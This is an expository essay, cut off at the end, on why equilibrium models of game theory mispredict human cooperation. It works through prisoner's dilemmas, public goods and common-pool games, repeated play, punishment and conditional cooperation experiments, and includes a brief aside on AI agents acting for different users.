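# Cooperation among AI agents and why equilibrium models mispredict human cooperation

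## Social dilemmas and models without context

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Social scientists use it to work out when self-interested agents will cooperate. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The simplest game theory models predict that no one will cooperate in these situations, but people often do, even with strangers.

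In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people in California each made a single choice, for real money, with an anonymous partner in the same classroom. The options were labeled only A and B. If both partners chose A, the cooperative option, each earned x dollars, where x was 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the session. If both chose B, each earned 2. If they differed, the one who chose B earned 7 and the other earned 1. Choosing B pays more whatever the partner does and whatever x is, so people who care only about their own earnings should never choose A. But 23 percent chose it when x was 3, and the share rose to 34, 51 and 60 percent when x was 4, 5 and 6.

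Contrary to the prediction, cooperation here is well above zero and varies with x, even though x doesn't affect which option earns more. Raising x both increases what the pair gains by cooperating and reduces the temptation to defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a set of experiments with 1,993 participants. A larger gain from joint cooperation raised cooperation throughout, while temptation affected cooperation only among people who played several games in a row.

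### Games, dominance and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The California experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher formulated at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With small numbers the payoffs look like this, the row player's first in each cell:

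| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns 1 more in either case, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the others do. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

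A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The theory in Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication". The prisoner's dilemma has one such equilibrium, mutual defection. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both players would get more if both cooperated, so an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome.

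In many games, a player has to guess correctly what the others will do to play an equilibrium. The prediction for the prisoner's dilemma is so firm because each player has a dominant action, which requires no guess.

### A public good among four players

For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Players choose how much to pay into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. Take four players with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included, so one token becomes 1.6 for the group. A player who pays in *x* tokens, when all four together pay in *X*, ends up with

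20 − *x* + 0.4*X*.

| Who pays in all 20 tokens | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to each player if it goes in the pot. A player therefore loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the other three do, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. If all four players follow it, each finishes with 20, whereas full contribution would have given each of them 32. The same conflict arises whenever a contributed token returns less than 1 to its contributor and more than 1 to the group as a whole. With four players, that means any return per player between 0.25 and 1.

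In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) describes a social dilemma in which a contribution of 10 units returns 5 units to every member of the group. In a group of ten, the contribution creates 50 units of benefit, but the contributor still loses 5. If the return to each member stays fixed, adding members makes cooperation more valuable to the group without giving any individual a better reason to contribute. Ostrom reports that people in experiments of this type nonetheless contribute 40 to 60 percent of what they have when they play only once.

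### Olson's groups and Hardin's pasture

A free-rider is someone who takes a benefit without helping to provide it. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes this passage as one of several forerunners and credits the economist Mancur Olson with the first general analysis.

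In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, although many scholars of politics had assumed they would, much as individuals act on their personal interests. For example, if a trade union's campaign wins higher pay for a whole trade, workers who gave nothing to the campaign also get the rise, and one worker's dues make almost no difference to whether it succeeds. A rational, self-interested worker therefore keeps the money, and so do all the others, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Olson argued that large groups could overcome this problem only through coercion, such as compulsory membership, or a separate benefit that goes only to those who pay. He expected some voluntary effort in small groups, though usually too little.

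According to Ostrom, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It underlies a presumption, common in policy textbooks, that people cannot solve such problems themselves and need rules from outside. Olson conceded that a group of altruists might act in its common interest, but he judged this possibility to be usually of no practical importance, which is an empirical claim that does not follow from the logic of his argument.

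Olson's point about numbers also needs qualifying. Ostrom's *Analyzing Collective Action* (2009) objects that he lumped together goods that behave differently as a group grows. National defence protects an additional citizen without protecting anyone else less, and that citizen can help pay for it, so a larger group may find it easier to provide. A fishery is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out and one person's catch leaves less for the others, so more users make matters worse.

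In *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman considers adding one more animal. The owner receives all the proceeds from the animal, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The damage from overgrazing is shared by everyone, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Since the sum is positive, he adds the animal, then another, and the other herdsmen do the same. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. He didn't specify how much the group loses, but if there are ten herdsmen and each added animal does 2 units of damage in total, the owner gains 1 and bears 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8, while the group as a whole loses 1.

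Hardin was mainly writing about population growth. For commons in general, he saw two remedies: private property where people can fence a resource, and coercive laws or taxes where they cannot, as with air and water. His pasture has no grazing rules and no neighbours who remember whose herd grew last year. In a later entry for Econlib, an online economics reference, he wrote that an "unmanaged" commons inevitably ends in ruin. That qualifier narrows his claim considerably, because the groups in Ostrom's field studies do manage their commons.

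### What the models leave out, and why

Hardin's pasture, like the two games above, is a context-free model. It describes a situation only by its players, actions, information and material payoffs, such as money, tokens or cattle. The players have no names, no shared past and no relationship, such as being neighbours or employer and employee. The model also leaves out what an act means to the players. Keeping 20 tokens might amount to dodging a tax, declining a raffle ticket or letting down a friend, and the payoffs could be identical in all three cases.

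Models without context also leave out norms, which are shared rules of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of breaches. Ostrom describes norms as shared understandings about which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden, but a payoff table cannot show that an action is forbidden.

Theorists have good reasons for leaving out so much context. The same few numbers can represent a traffic jam, a run on scarce goods or the organising of a union, and the resulting predictions are precise. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) recalls that John von Neumann reduced games that unfold over time to a single stage at which all players choose their strategies simultaneously, and describes a Nash equilibrium of such a game as a complete prediction. If everyone also knows the payoffs, players decide independently and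 no outside authority enforces agreements, the prediction for a dilemma played once is, in Ostrom's words, "unambiguous—zero cooperation". Ostrom notes that the approach succeeds in experimental markets, where behaviour comes close to the predicted equilibrium within about five rounds. Its predictions fail specifically in situations like the ones Olson and Hardin described.

In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling warned of "a danger in too much abstractness", because removing detail can change the game itself. Two people on a train who need to get off at the same station, and cannot confer, may manage it because of something on the platform, an announcement they both hear, or a shared memory. The formal structure of their problem does not help them choose a station. Schelling thought that adversaries trying to keep a war limited rely on similar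 details, such as precedent or the layout of a map. Rational players use these details because they work, and he held that an analyst cannot deduce beforehand which ones will work, just as one cannot prove that a joke is funny.

This argument does not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma. Context helps Schelling's players settle on one of several possible outcomes, but a prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium. A player who wants only money should defect even when certain that the partner will cooperate. If context affects how people play this game, it must change what they want or what game they think they are playing.

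### Money and utility

In game theory, payoffs stand for utility, which represents a player's preferences over outcomes, whatever those preferences concern. The idea that utility equals the player's own material payoff is an extra assumption, and it accounts for much of the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour.

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) distinguishes a game protocol, which is the rules of play and the money that each outcome pays, from a game, which also includes the subjects' preferences. Experimenters control the protocol but have usually just assumed the preferences. In his example, a proposer can offer to split a sum equally or offer the responder 10 percent. The responder may refuse the 10 percent, in which case neither gets anything. If both want only money, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts it. But some responders would rather both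 get nothing than accept 10 percent, and a proposer who knows this does better to offer half. Equilibrium reasoning then predicts the equal split. Observing an equal split therefore shows that at least one of the experimenter's assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge is false, and it may just be the assumption that responders care only about money.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player values the partner's payoff at some fraction *a* of their own, an idea that Charness and colleagues trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*a* and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. Once *a* exceeds one half, cooperating is the dominant action, even though the monetary payoffs and the definition of equilibrium are unchanged.

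If theorists may choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can count against their theory. *Has game theory been refuted?* (2006, *Journal of Philosophy*) rejects both the idea that refined preferences can rescue the theory from any result and the idea that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma refuted it long ago. Evidence about preferences from outside the disputed choices can help. In *Monetary payoffs and utility in laboratory experiments*, Veszteg and Funaki (2018) found that the game participants perceived differed from the intended one in 40 to 80 percent of cases, and that more than 40 percent of participants reported an aim other than making money. This supports Gintis's (2005) recommendation to keep modelling people as rational but drop the assumption that rational people must be selfish. However, a fixed regard for a partner's earnings cannot explain why someone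 would cooperate under one description of a game and defect under another with the same payoffs.

### Agents that act for different users

Whether an AI agent is self-interested depends partly on how people design it. A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions in an environment, often on behalf of a user. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that machine agents would often act for particular people while affecting others, and called for research on settings where interests partly conflict. Such settings include buying, negotiating and sharing resources. If four users each tell an agent to get as much as it can from the same pool of computing time, they have come close to building the selfish players of the textbook. The agents may also have no history together and no reason to expect another meeting, so a model without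 context could describe them better than it describes a village of herdsmen.

How far it does so depends on what the agents learned in training, what their users tell them and the rules they interact under. Many groups will also include people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in a human group change when its members believe one of them is an AI.

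## Repeated play and the excess of equilibria

The standard explanation in game theory for why selfish people might cooperate is that they expect to meet again. Someone who defects gains now but may lose later, when the partner stops cooperating. This explanation is mathematically sound, and experiments support much of it. However, repetition also makes a great many other outcomes rational, including permanent mutual defection.

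### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets 0. Suppose the same two people play it repeatedly, and after each round there is a fixed probability δ that they will play another. Both use the strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then always defect", which game theorists call grim trigger. They therefore cooperate in every round, and each expects to earn

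2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who instead defects in the first round gets 3. The partner then defects for the rest of the game, and the best response is to defect too, for 1 per round. That comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. Delaying defection doesn't change the comparison, because the players face the same future payoffs in every round as long as both have cooperated so far.

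| Probability of another round | Expected number of rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection for the rest of the game, neither can do better than defect. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating at any point, including points reached only after someone has defected.

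### Games with a known last round

Now suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so both defect in it, as they would in a single game. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperation cannot earn a reward and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it would also rule out cooperation in a game of a thousand rounds. It cannot begin when the ending is random, because no round is certain to be the last.

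People do not behave this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students in New York play up to 30 games of known length, with a new partner for each game. Some games lasted four rounds and others eight. With the "easy" payoffs, a lone defector gained modestly and the partner lost modestly, while the "difficult" payoffs made both amounts much larger. By the second half of the session, when the students had plenty of experience, the cooperation rates were as follows:

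| Game | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult payoffs, four rounds | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult payoffs, eight rounds | 57% | 4% |
| Easy payoffs, four rounds | 45% | 4% |
| Easy payoffs, eight rounds | 88% | 3% |

Backward induction gets the last column nearly right and the first column badly wrong. Most students came to cooperate with a cooperative partner up to some chosen round and defect from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played, so cooperation unraveled from the end, but very slowly. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games using their estimates of how each student learned, cooperation was still declining, but first-round rates could stay above 80 percent even after long experience.

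A common explanation for cooperation in games with a known last round is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this with an eight-round game whose payoffs favored cooperation less than those of a four-round game, chosen so that cooperating in either required the same confidence in a partner. If the number of steps mattered, the longer game should have produced more cooperation at the start, but the two rates did not differ significantly. The students seem to have weighed the gains from mutual cooperation, which grow with the number of rounds, against the risk of exploitation, which a cautious cooperator faces in only one round however long the game.

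In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that such cooperation can also be rational if players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. Even a small chance that the partner is a genuine reciprocator can make it worthwhile for a selfish player to cooperate until near the end. Such reciprocators may well exist. Embrey and colleagues describe an online experiment by Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 percent of them never defected first, even though this cost them money.

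Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random than in games of known length with the same expected number of rounds. The evidence is less clear for larger groups. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite a public goods experiment in which a random ending did not raise contributions overall, though contributions fell less at the end.

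### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is only one of many equilibria when δ is high. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every δ, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than to always defect too. The folk theorem describes which other outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

Let *vᵢ* be player *i*'s average payoff per round, and let *mᵢ* be the lowest payoff the other players can hold player *i* to when *i* responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *mᵢ* is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Suppose some pattern of play can produce a combination of average payoffs in which *vᵢ* > *mᵢ* for every player. According to the theorem, and subject to a technical condition, there is some δ* < 1 such that whenever δ > δ*, a subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. So if players are likely enough to meet again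 and can see what everyone does, almost any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone can be stable. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) credits this general version to Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986, after several theorists had proved narrower ones.

For example, all the patterns below are equilibria of the running prisoner's dilemma when the probability of another round is 0.9. If either player departs from the pattern, both defect from then on.

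| Pattern | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Both cooperate for two rounds, then Row defects on Column for one, and so on | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| The same, with Column defecting on Row | 1.33 | 2.33 |

In the third pattern, Column accepts exploitation in one round out of three because refusing would lead to permanent defection and an average payoff of 1. The payoffs don't rule this pattern out or make it less stable than equal treatment. Both players prefer full cooperation to mutual defection, but they disagree about the lopsided patterns.

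The theory made one firm prediction for a single prisoner's dilemma, which the evidence contradicted, but it allows so many outcomes in the repeated game that little evidence could contradict it. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Working out which equilibrium people will play is the problem of equilibrium selection. Economists often deal with it by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is as good as possible for them jointly, an assumption that experimenters can check.

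### What people do above and below the threshold

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. The participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, mostly with a random ending, and kept the same partner within each game. For any payoffs, the calculation above gives the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round when the game's actual δ was below that threshold and when it was at or above it. Games played only once are counted as below the threshold.

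| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The theory predicts the direction of the effect well. The gap more than doubles with experience, mostly because people who start out cooperating below the threshold learn to stop. But above the threshold, where everyone could do better by cooperating, about half still defect in the first round. So the assumption that players find the best equilibrium does not hold in general.

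Part of the reason is that the threshold calculation assumes the partner will cooperate at first. Suppose a player in the running example believes that the partner uses grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger then earns more than constant defection only if *p* is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. This requires certainty at δ = 0.5, a probability of one third at 0.75, and only one ninth at 0.9. In experiments with the same payoffs, apart from scale, 40 percent of people opened their seventh game by cooperating when δ was 0.75, and 70 percent did when it was 0.9. One group of 20 people played with δ at 0.75 and the same temptation to defect, but lost eight times as much by cooperating with a defector. The equilibrium threshold, which does not depend on that loss, was still 0.5, yet nobody in this group opened the seventh game by cooperating.

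A stricter test allows for this uncertainty. Theorists call cooperation risk dominant when grim trigger would do better than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to use either, which in the running example requires δ to be at least two thirds. In the first round of the fifteenth game, 63 percent of people cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20 percent when it was not. But the test leaves a lot unexplained. Two sets of payoffs both passed it when δ was 0.875, yet 86 percent of people cooperated in the first round under one and 30 percent under the other.

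People do retaliate, as the theory requires. Most of their behaviour fits constant defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move). But their choices also depend on experiences that should be irrelevant to a new game with a new partner. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in a new game if their previous partner had opened by cooperating, and about 6 points more likely if their previous game had happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people use these experiences to judge how many others will cooperate. If so, two groups with identical payoffs and similar initial beliefs could come to cooperate at different rates because of a few early encounters.

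### Changing partners and larger groups

In a large population, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Retaliation then has to come from other people, which economists call community enforcement. Wolitzky notes that if everyone could see everyone else's actions, the δ needed for a grim-trigger threat would not depend on the number of players. In most large groups, though, people see only a small part of what others do.

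Wolitzky's survey explains a surprising result that Michihiro Kandori published in 1992. Universal cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium even when people are paired at random each round, cannot recognise one another and see only what their own partner does. In this equilibrium, each person cooperates until a partner defects and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who started it. Because defection spreads exponentially at first, the expected length of the game needs to be large only relative to the logarithm of the population.

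One difficulty is that a person who meets a defector early on may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Glenn Ellison solved this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for instance by letting a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time. The milder version also survives rare mistakes in a group of fixed size, but not if the group keeps growing while each member's error rate stays the same, because someone is then always setting off a new collapse.

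People who never cooperate do even more damage. If one person in a hundred always defects, a group of ten has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, while a group of a thousand will contain around ten. Wolitzky reports a theorem, from work with Takuo Sugaya, that any fixed share of such people, however small, lowers average payoffs in a large anonymous population to about the level of mutual defection. This holds in every equilibrium, however likely people are to meet again. When a large population already contains some defectors, one more barely changes what anyone else sees, so a rational person can always defect without being punished.

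Two people who recognise each other and meet often can enforce cooperation between themselves, but in a large population each pair meets rarely, so recognition alone is not enough. Someone who sees one partner's action per round needs about as many rounds as there are people to keep track of them all, and by then the penalty may come too late to deter anyone. Gossip can help because a partner can pass on an opinion of everybody else, so the amount each person learns per round grows with the population. With such gossip, cooperation can again be an equilibrium in the model.

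Experiments suggest that anonymous enforcement supports even less cooperation among people than the theory allows. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a study by Duffy and Ochs that used the running payoffs (again apart from scale) and a δ of 0.9. Cooperation rose slightly with experience among fixed pairs. In groups of 6 and 14 with random, anonymous partners, it settled at about the level expected when people play only once, although Kandori's equilibrium was available. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, but their payoffs were more favourable to it, and about a third of the strategies they identified were unconditional cooperation, which doesn't punish defection.

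In that study, cooperation ended up higher when participants could see who had done what than when they saw the same actions without names. In the second round, 89 percent cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else, compared with 62 percent if the new partner had defected. Participants reacted much more strongly to their own experience. When they met the same partner again, 96 percent cooperated if that partner had cooperated with them, and 40 percent if the partner had defected. So people do punish defection against others, but less readily than defection against themselves.

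### Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour

When members of a group punish a defector by defecting themselves, they also hurt everyone who has been cooperating. A sanction aimed at the offender avoids this. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that such sanctions can keep cooperation stable when successful behaviour spreads through a population. More troublingly, the same sanctions can also stabilise behaviour that benefits nobody.

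In the four-player public goods game from the last section, a player who contributes all 20 tokens loses 12 by doing so. Suppose each of the other three will pay 1 token to take 5 away from anyone who contributes nothing. A free-rider would then save 12 tokens but lose 15, so contributing would leave a player better off. But the same fines would support a rule that every player must burn 12 tokens. Anyone who refused would again save 12 and lose 15, so four selfish players could go on burning tokens indefinitely. They could stop only by leaving the group or agreeing together to change the rule.

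Imposing a fine also costs 1 token. A player who contributes but never fines anyone saves that token each time somebody breaks the rule, and still benefits from the contributions that other people's fines secure. This is second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors is itself a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. The group could fine these cooperators too, but someone would have to pay to impose those fines, and players could free-ride on that as well.

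Punishers are at only a small disadvantage if almost everyone obeys, because they rarely have to act. Their disadvantage is largest when defectors are common, which makes it hard to see how punishment gets started. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes one answer, a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which people punish together once enough of them are willing, so nobody has to confront a group of defectors alone. Each punisher's disadvantage shrinks as more people take part. This makes punishment easier to sustain, but it doesn't determine what the group will punish.

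Repetition and punishment can explain how cooperation survives among selfish people once they expect it of each other. They cannot explain the cooperation in the Californian classrooms, where people played only once. They also cannot explain how a group comes to share one set of expectations when many would be stable. Bowles and Gintis call this gap the "missing choreographer", according to Wolitzky, who knows of no work on whether coordinating on an equilibrium of a repeated game gets harder as groups grow. Two villages with identical lakes and boats could divide their catch differently, one sharing it equally and the other giving most of it to a few families, and both arrangements could be equally stable. To predict how either village divides its catch, an observer would need to know what the villagers expect of one another and what they punish, which a table of payoffs doesn't show.

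## What people do in cooperation experiments

Economists have run versions of the four-player public goods game hundreds of times, usually with students who sit at separate screens and never learn who else is in their group. A selfish player who understands the payoffs should contribute nothing, whether the game lasts one round or ten. Most people instead contribute around half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds, and researchers still disagree about why.

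### Contributions start high and then fall

Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993) surveyed the early experiments and found that in single games and the opening rounds of longer ones, players typically contributed about halfway between nothing and the level best for the group. Contributions declined with repetition. Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003) combined 27 studies and found that players contributed an average of about 38 percent of their tokens over all rounds. They gave more when each contributed token returned more, when they could talk and when they stayed with the same groupmates, and less if they had played such games before.

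The return on a token seems to matter less when people decide only once. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) gave members of the British public and Austrian students 100 units each, in groups of four, and asked for a single contribution. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member in some groups and 0.8 in others. The higher return cuts a contributor's loss on each unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles what the others receive, but people gave 40 to 50 percent in both cases. They also expected about the same from their groupmates. In the Californian prisoner's dilemmas, however, cooperation rose steeply with the gain from it, so a finding from one dilemma may not carry over to another.

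James Andreoni's *Why Free Ride?* (1988) suggests that the decline doesn't happen only because players learn that contributing loses money. Andreoni had groups of five play ten rounds, then surprised them by announcing that they would play again. In groups with fixed membership, contributions returned to roughly their first-round level. When he reshuffled the groups after every round, the restart had only a brief effect. If players had stopped contributing only because they had learned that it loses money, they would have had no reason to start again.

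### Conditional cooperators

Another possibility is that many people are willing to contribute as long as others do. This is hard to see clearly in ordinary play, because someone who gives 5 tokens might be ungenerous or might expect little from the others. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr separated willingness from expectations in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), using a technique called the strategy method.

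Each of the 44 participants had 20 tokens and belonged to a group of four, with the usual return of 0.4 per token. Everyone first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group. The other three made their ordinary contributions, and the chosen member contributed the amount in their table for the average of those three. Since the draw could pick anyone, what participants wrote in any of the 21 rows could cost them money. A selfish player who understands the game writes 0 in every row.

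About half the participants were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others, and about 30 percent contributed nothing regardless of what the others gave. Many conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and people almost never gave more. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) report in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that later experiments found similar patterns, which made conditional cooperation the leading explanation for why contributions start high and then decline.

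To see how this mix of people produces a decline, suppose three conditional cooperators and one free-rider form a group. In the first round, the conditional cooperators give 10 tokens each and the free-rider gives nothing. From then on, each conditional cooperator gives the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round.

| Round | Each conditional cooperator gives | Free-rider gives | Group average |
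|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 |

Contributions in this group fall even though nobody has learned anything about the payoffs or become less willing to cooperate. They can also fall without a free-rider. If all four players give 90 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, contributions fall from 10 tokens in the first round to about 4 in the tenth. Contributions in real groups usually decline more slowly than in the table, partly because people revise their expectations gradually.

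For a conditional cooperator, the best choice in a public goods game depends on what others will do, as in the repeated games of the last section. A group made up entirely of conditional cooperators could settle at a high or low level of cooperation, depending on what its members expect at the start.

This explanation assumes that people's willingness to match others stays the same while their expectations change. Fischbacher and Gächter supported that assumption in a later experiment, where people's tables and stated expectations together predicted their contributions fairly well. But each participant filled in the table only once. Andreozzi and colleagues had participants fill it in again in each of ten rounds. In their two-person game, each player could send 0, 50 or 100 tokens to a partner, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player responded after seeing the first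 player's choice. All 134 students had passed a comprehension test and played four practice rounds, and they changed partners every round.

At the start, 67 percent of the students were conditional cooperators and 22 percent were unconditionally selfish. Only 26 percent kept the same responses throughout. Over three quarters of those who began selfish still mostly chose that way in the last five rounds, compared with 30 percent of those who began by matching their partner exactly. Many of the matchers ended up giving nothing whatever their partner did, while almost nobody moved in the other direction. They may have become less willing to reciprocate because other people disappointed them, or they may have only gradually worked out that reciprocating cost them money. Either way, a table that people fill in before play begins does not measure a fixed type.

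### Paying to punish free-riders

In the ordinary game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free-rider only by giving less. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter showed players what each groupmate had contributed after each round and let them pay to reduce specific groupmates' earnings. By backward induction, selfish players would never pay for this in a game of known length, so the threat of punishment should have no effect and contributions should stay at zero.

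Fehr and Gächter ran ten rounds with punishment and ten without, both in fixed groups and in groups that they reshuffled every round. Average contributions, as a share of what players had, were as follows:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same members throughout | 38% | 85% |

In fixed groups, a player might punish in the hope of earning more later. That motive is much weaker when groups change, and Fehr and Gächter removed it in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by never putting any of the 240 students with the same person twice. A student could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another group member. Over six rounds, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once, and about three quarters of all punishments went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. If a punished student then behaved better,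 only strangers in later groups benefited. So most of the students did not leave the punishing to others, as second-order free-riders would.

Higher contributions do not necessarily make a group richer, because each punishment costs both the punisher and the target money. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Punishment raised net earnings only in the long games, where the threat of it eventually kept contributions high with few fines. In some societies, people also fine generous contributors.

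### Talk and fines in a common pool

In the public goods game, everyone can see that the group does best when all four players contribute everything. Users of a fishery or a well have a harder problem, because they first have to work out how much they can take. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, built a common-pool resource game with this feature to test whether groups could govern themselves through agreements ("covenants"), fines ("swords") or both.

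Eight players each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round. A token kept out of the pool earned 5 cents. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool in total, each of them earned

23 − 0.25*X* cents,

so every additional token lowered the return on all the others. The group does best when one more token adds exactly 5 cents to the pool's total earnings of 23*X* − 0.25*X*². This gives 23 − 0.5*X* = 5, or *X* = 36. An individual who puts in *x* tokens bears only part of the fall in returns, and will stop when 23 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* = 5. With eight identical players, *X* = 8*x*, so each puts in 8 tokens and the group puts in 64. At that equilibrium a token in the pool earns 7 cents, compared with 14 cents if the group had stopped at 36.

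A group's gain is what it earns from the pool beyond the 5 cents per token available outside it. The equilibrium yields about 40 percent of the largest possible gain. Ostrom (1999) reports that groups with 10 tokens each, who could neither talk nor fine one another, averaged 37 percent. This average is close to the equilibrium, but individuals rarely chose the 8 tokens it predicts. They put in more and more until returns dropped sharply, cut back, and then started again. With 25 tokens each, the equilibrium is the same, yet groups averaged −3 percent, far below the prediction and slightly worse than if nobody had used the pool.

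In some sessions, the experimenters let players sit together and talk before each round after the tenth. Players then returned to their terminals and chose in private. Afterwards they learned the group's total, which could reveal that somebody had broken an agreement but not who.

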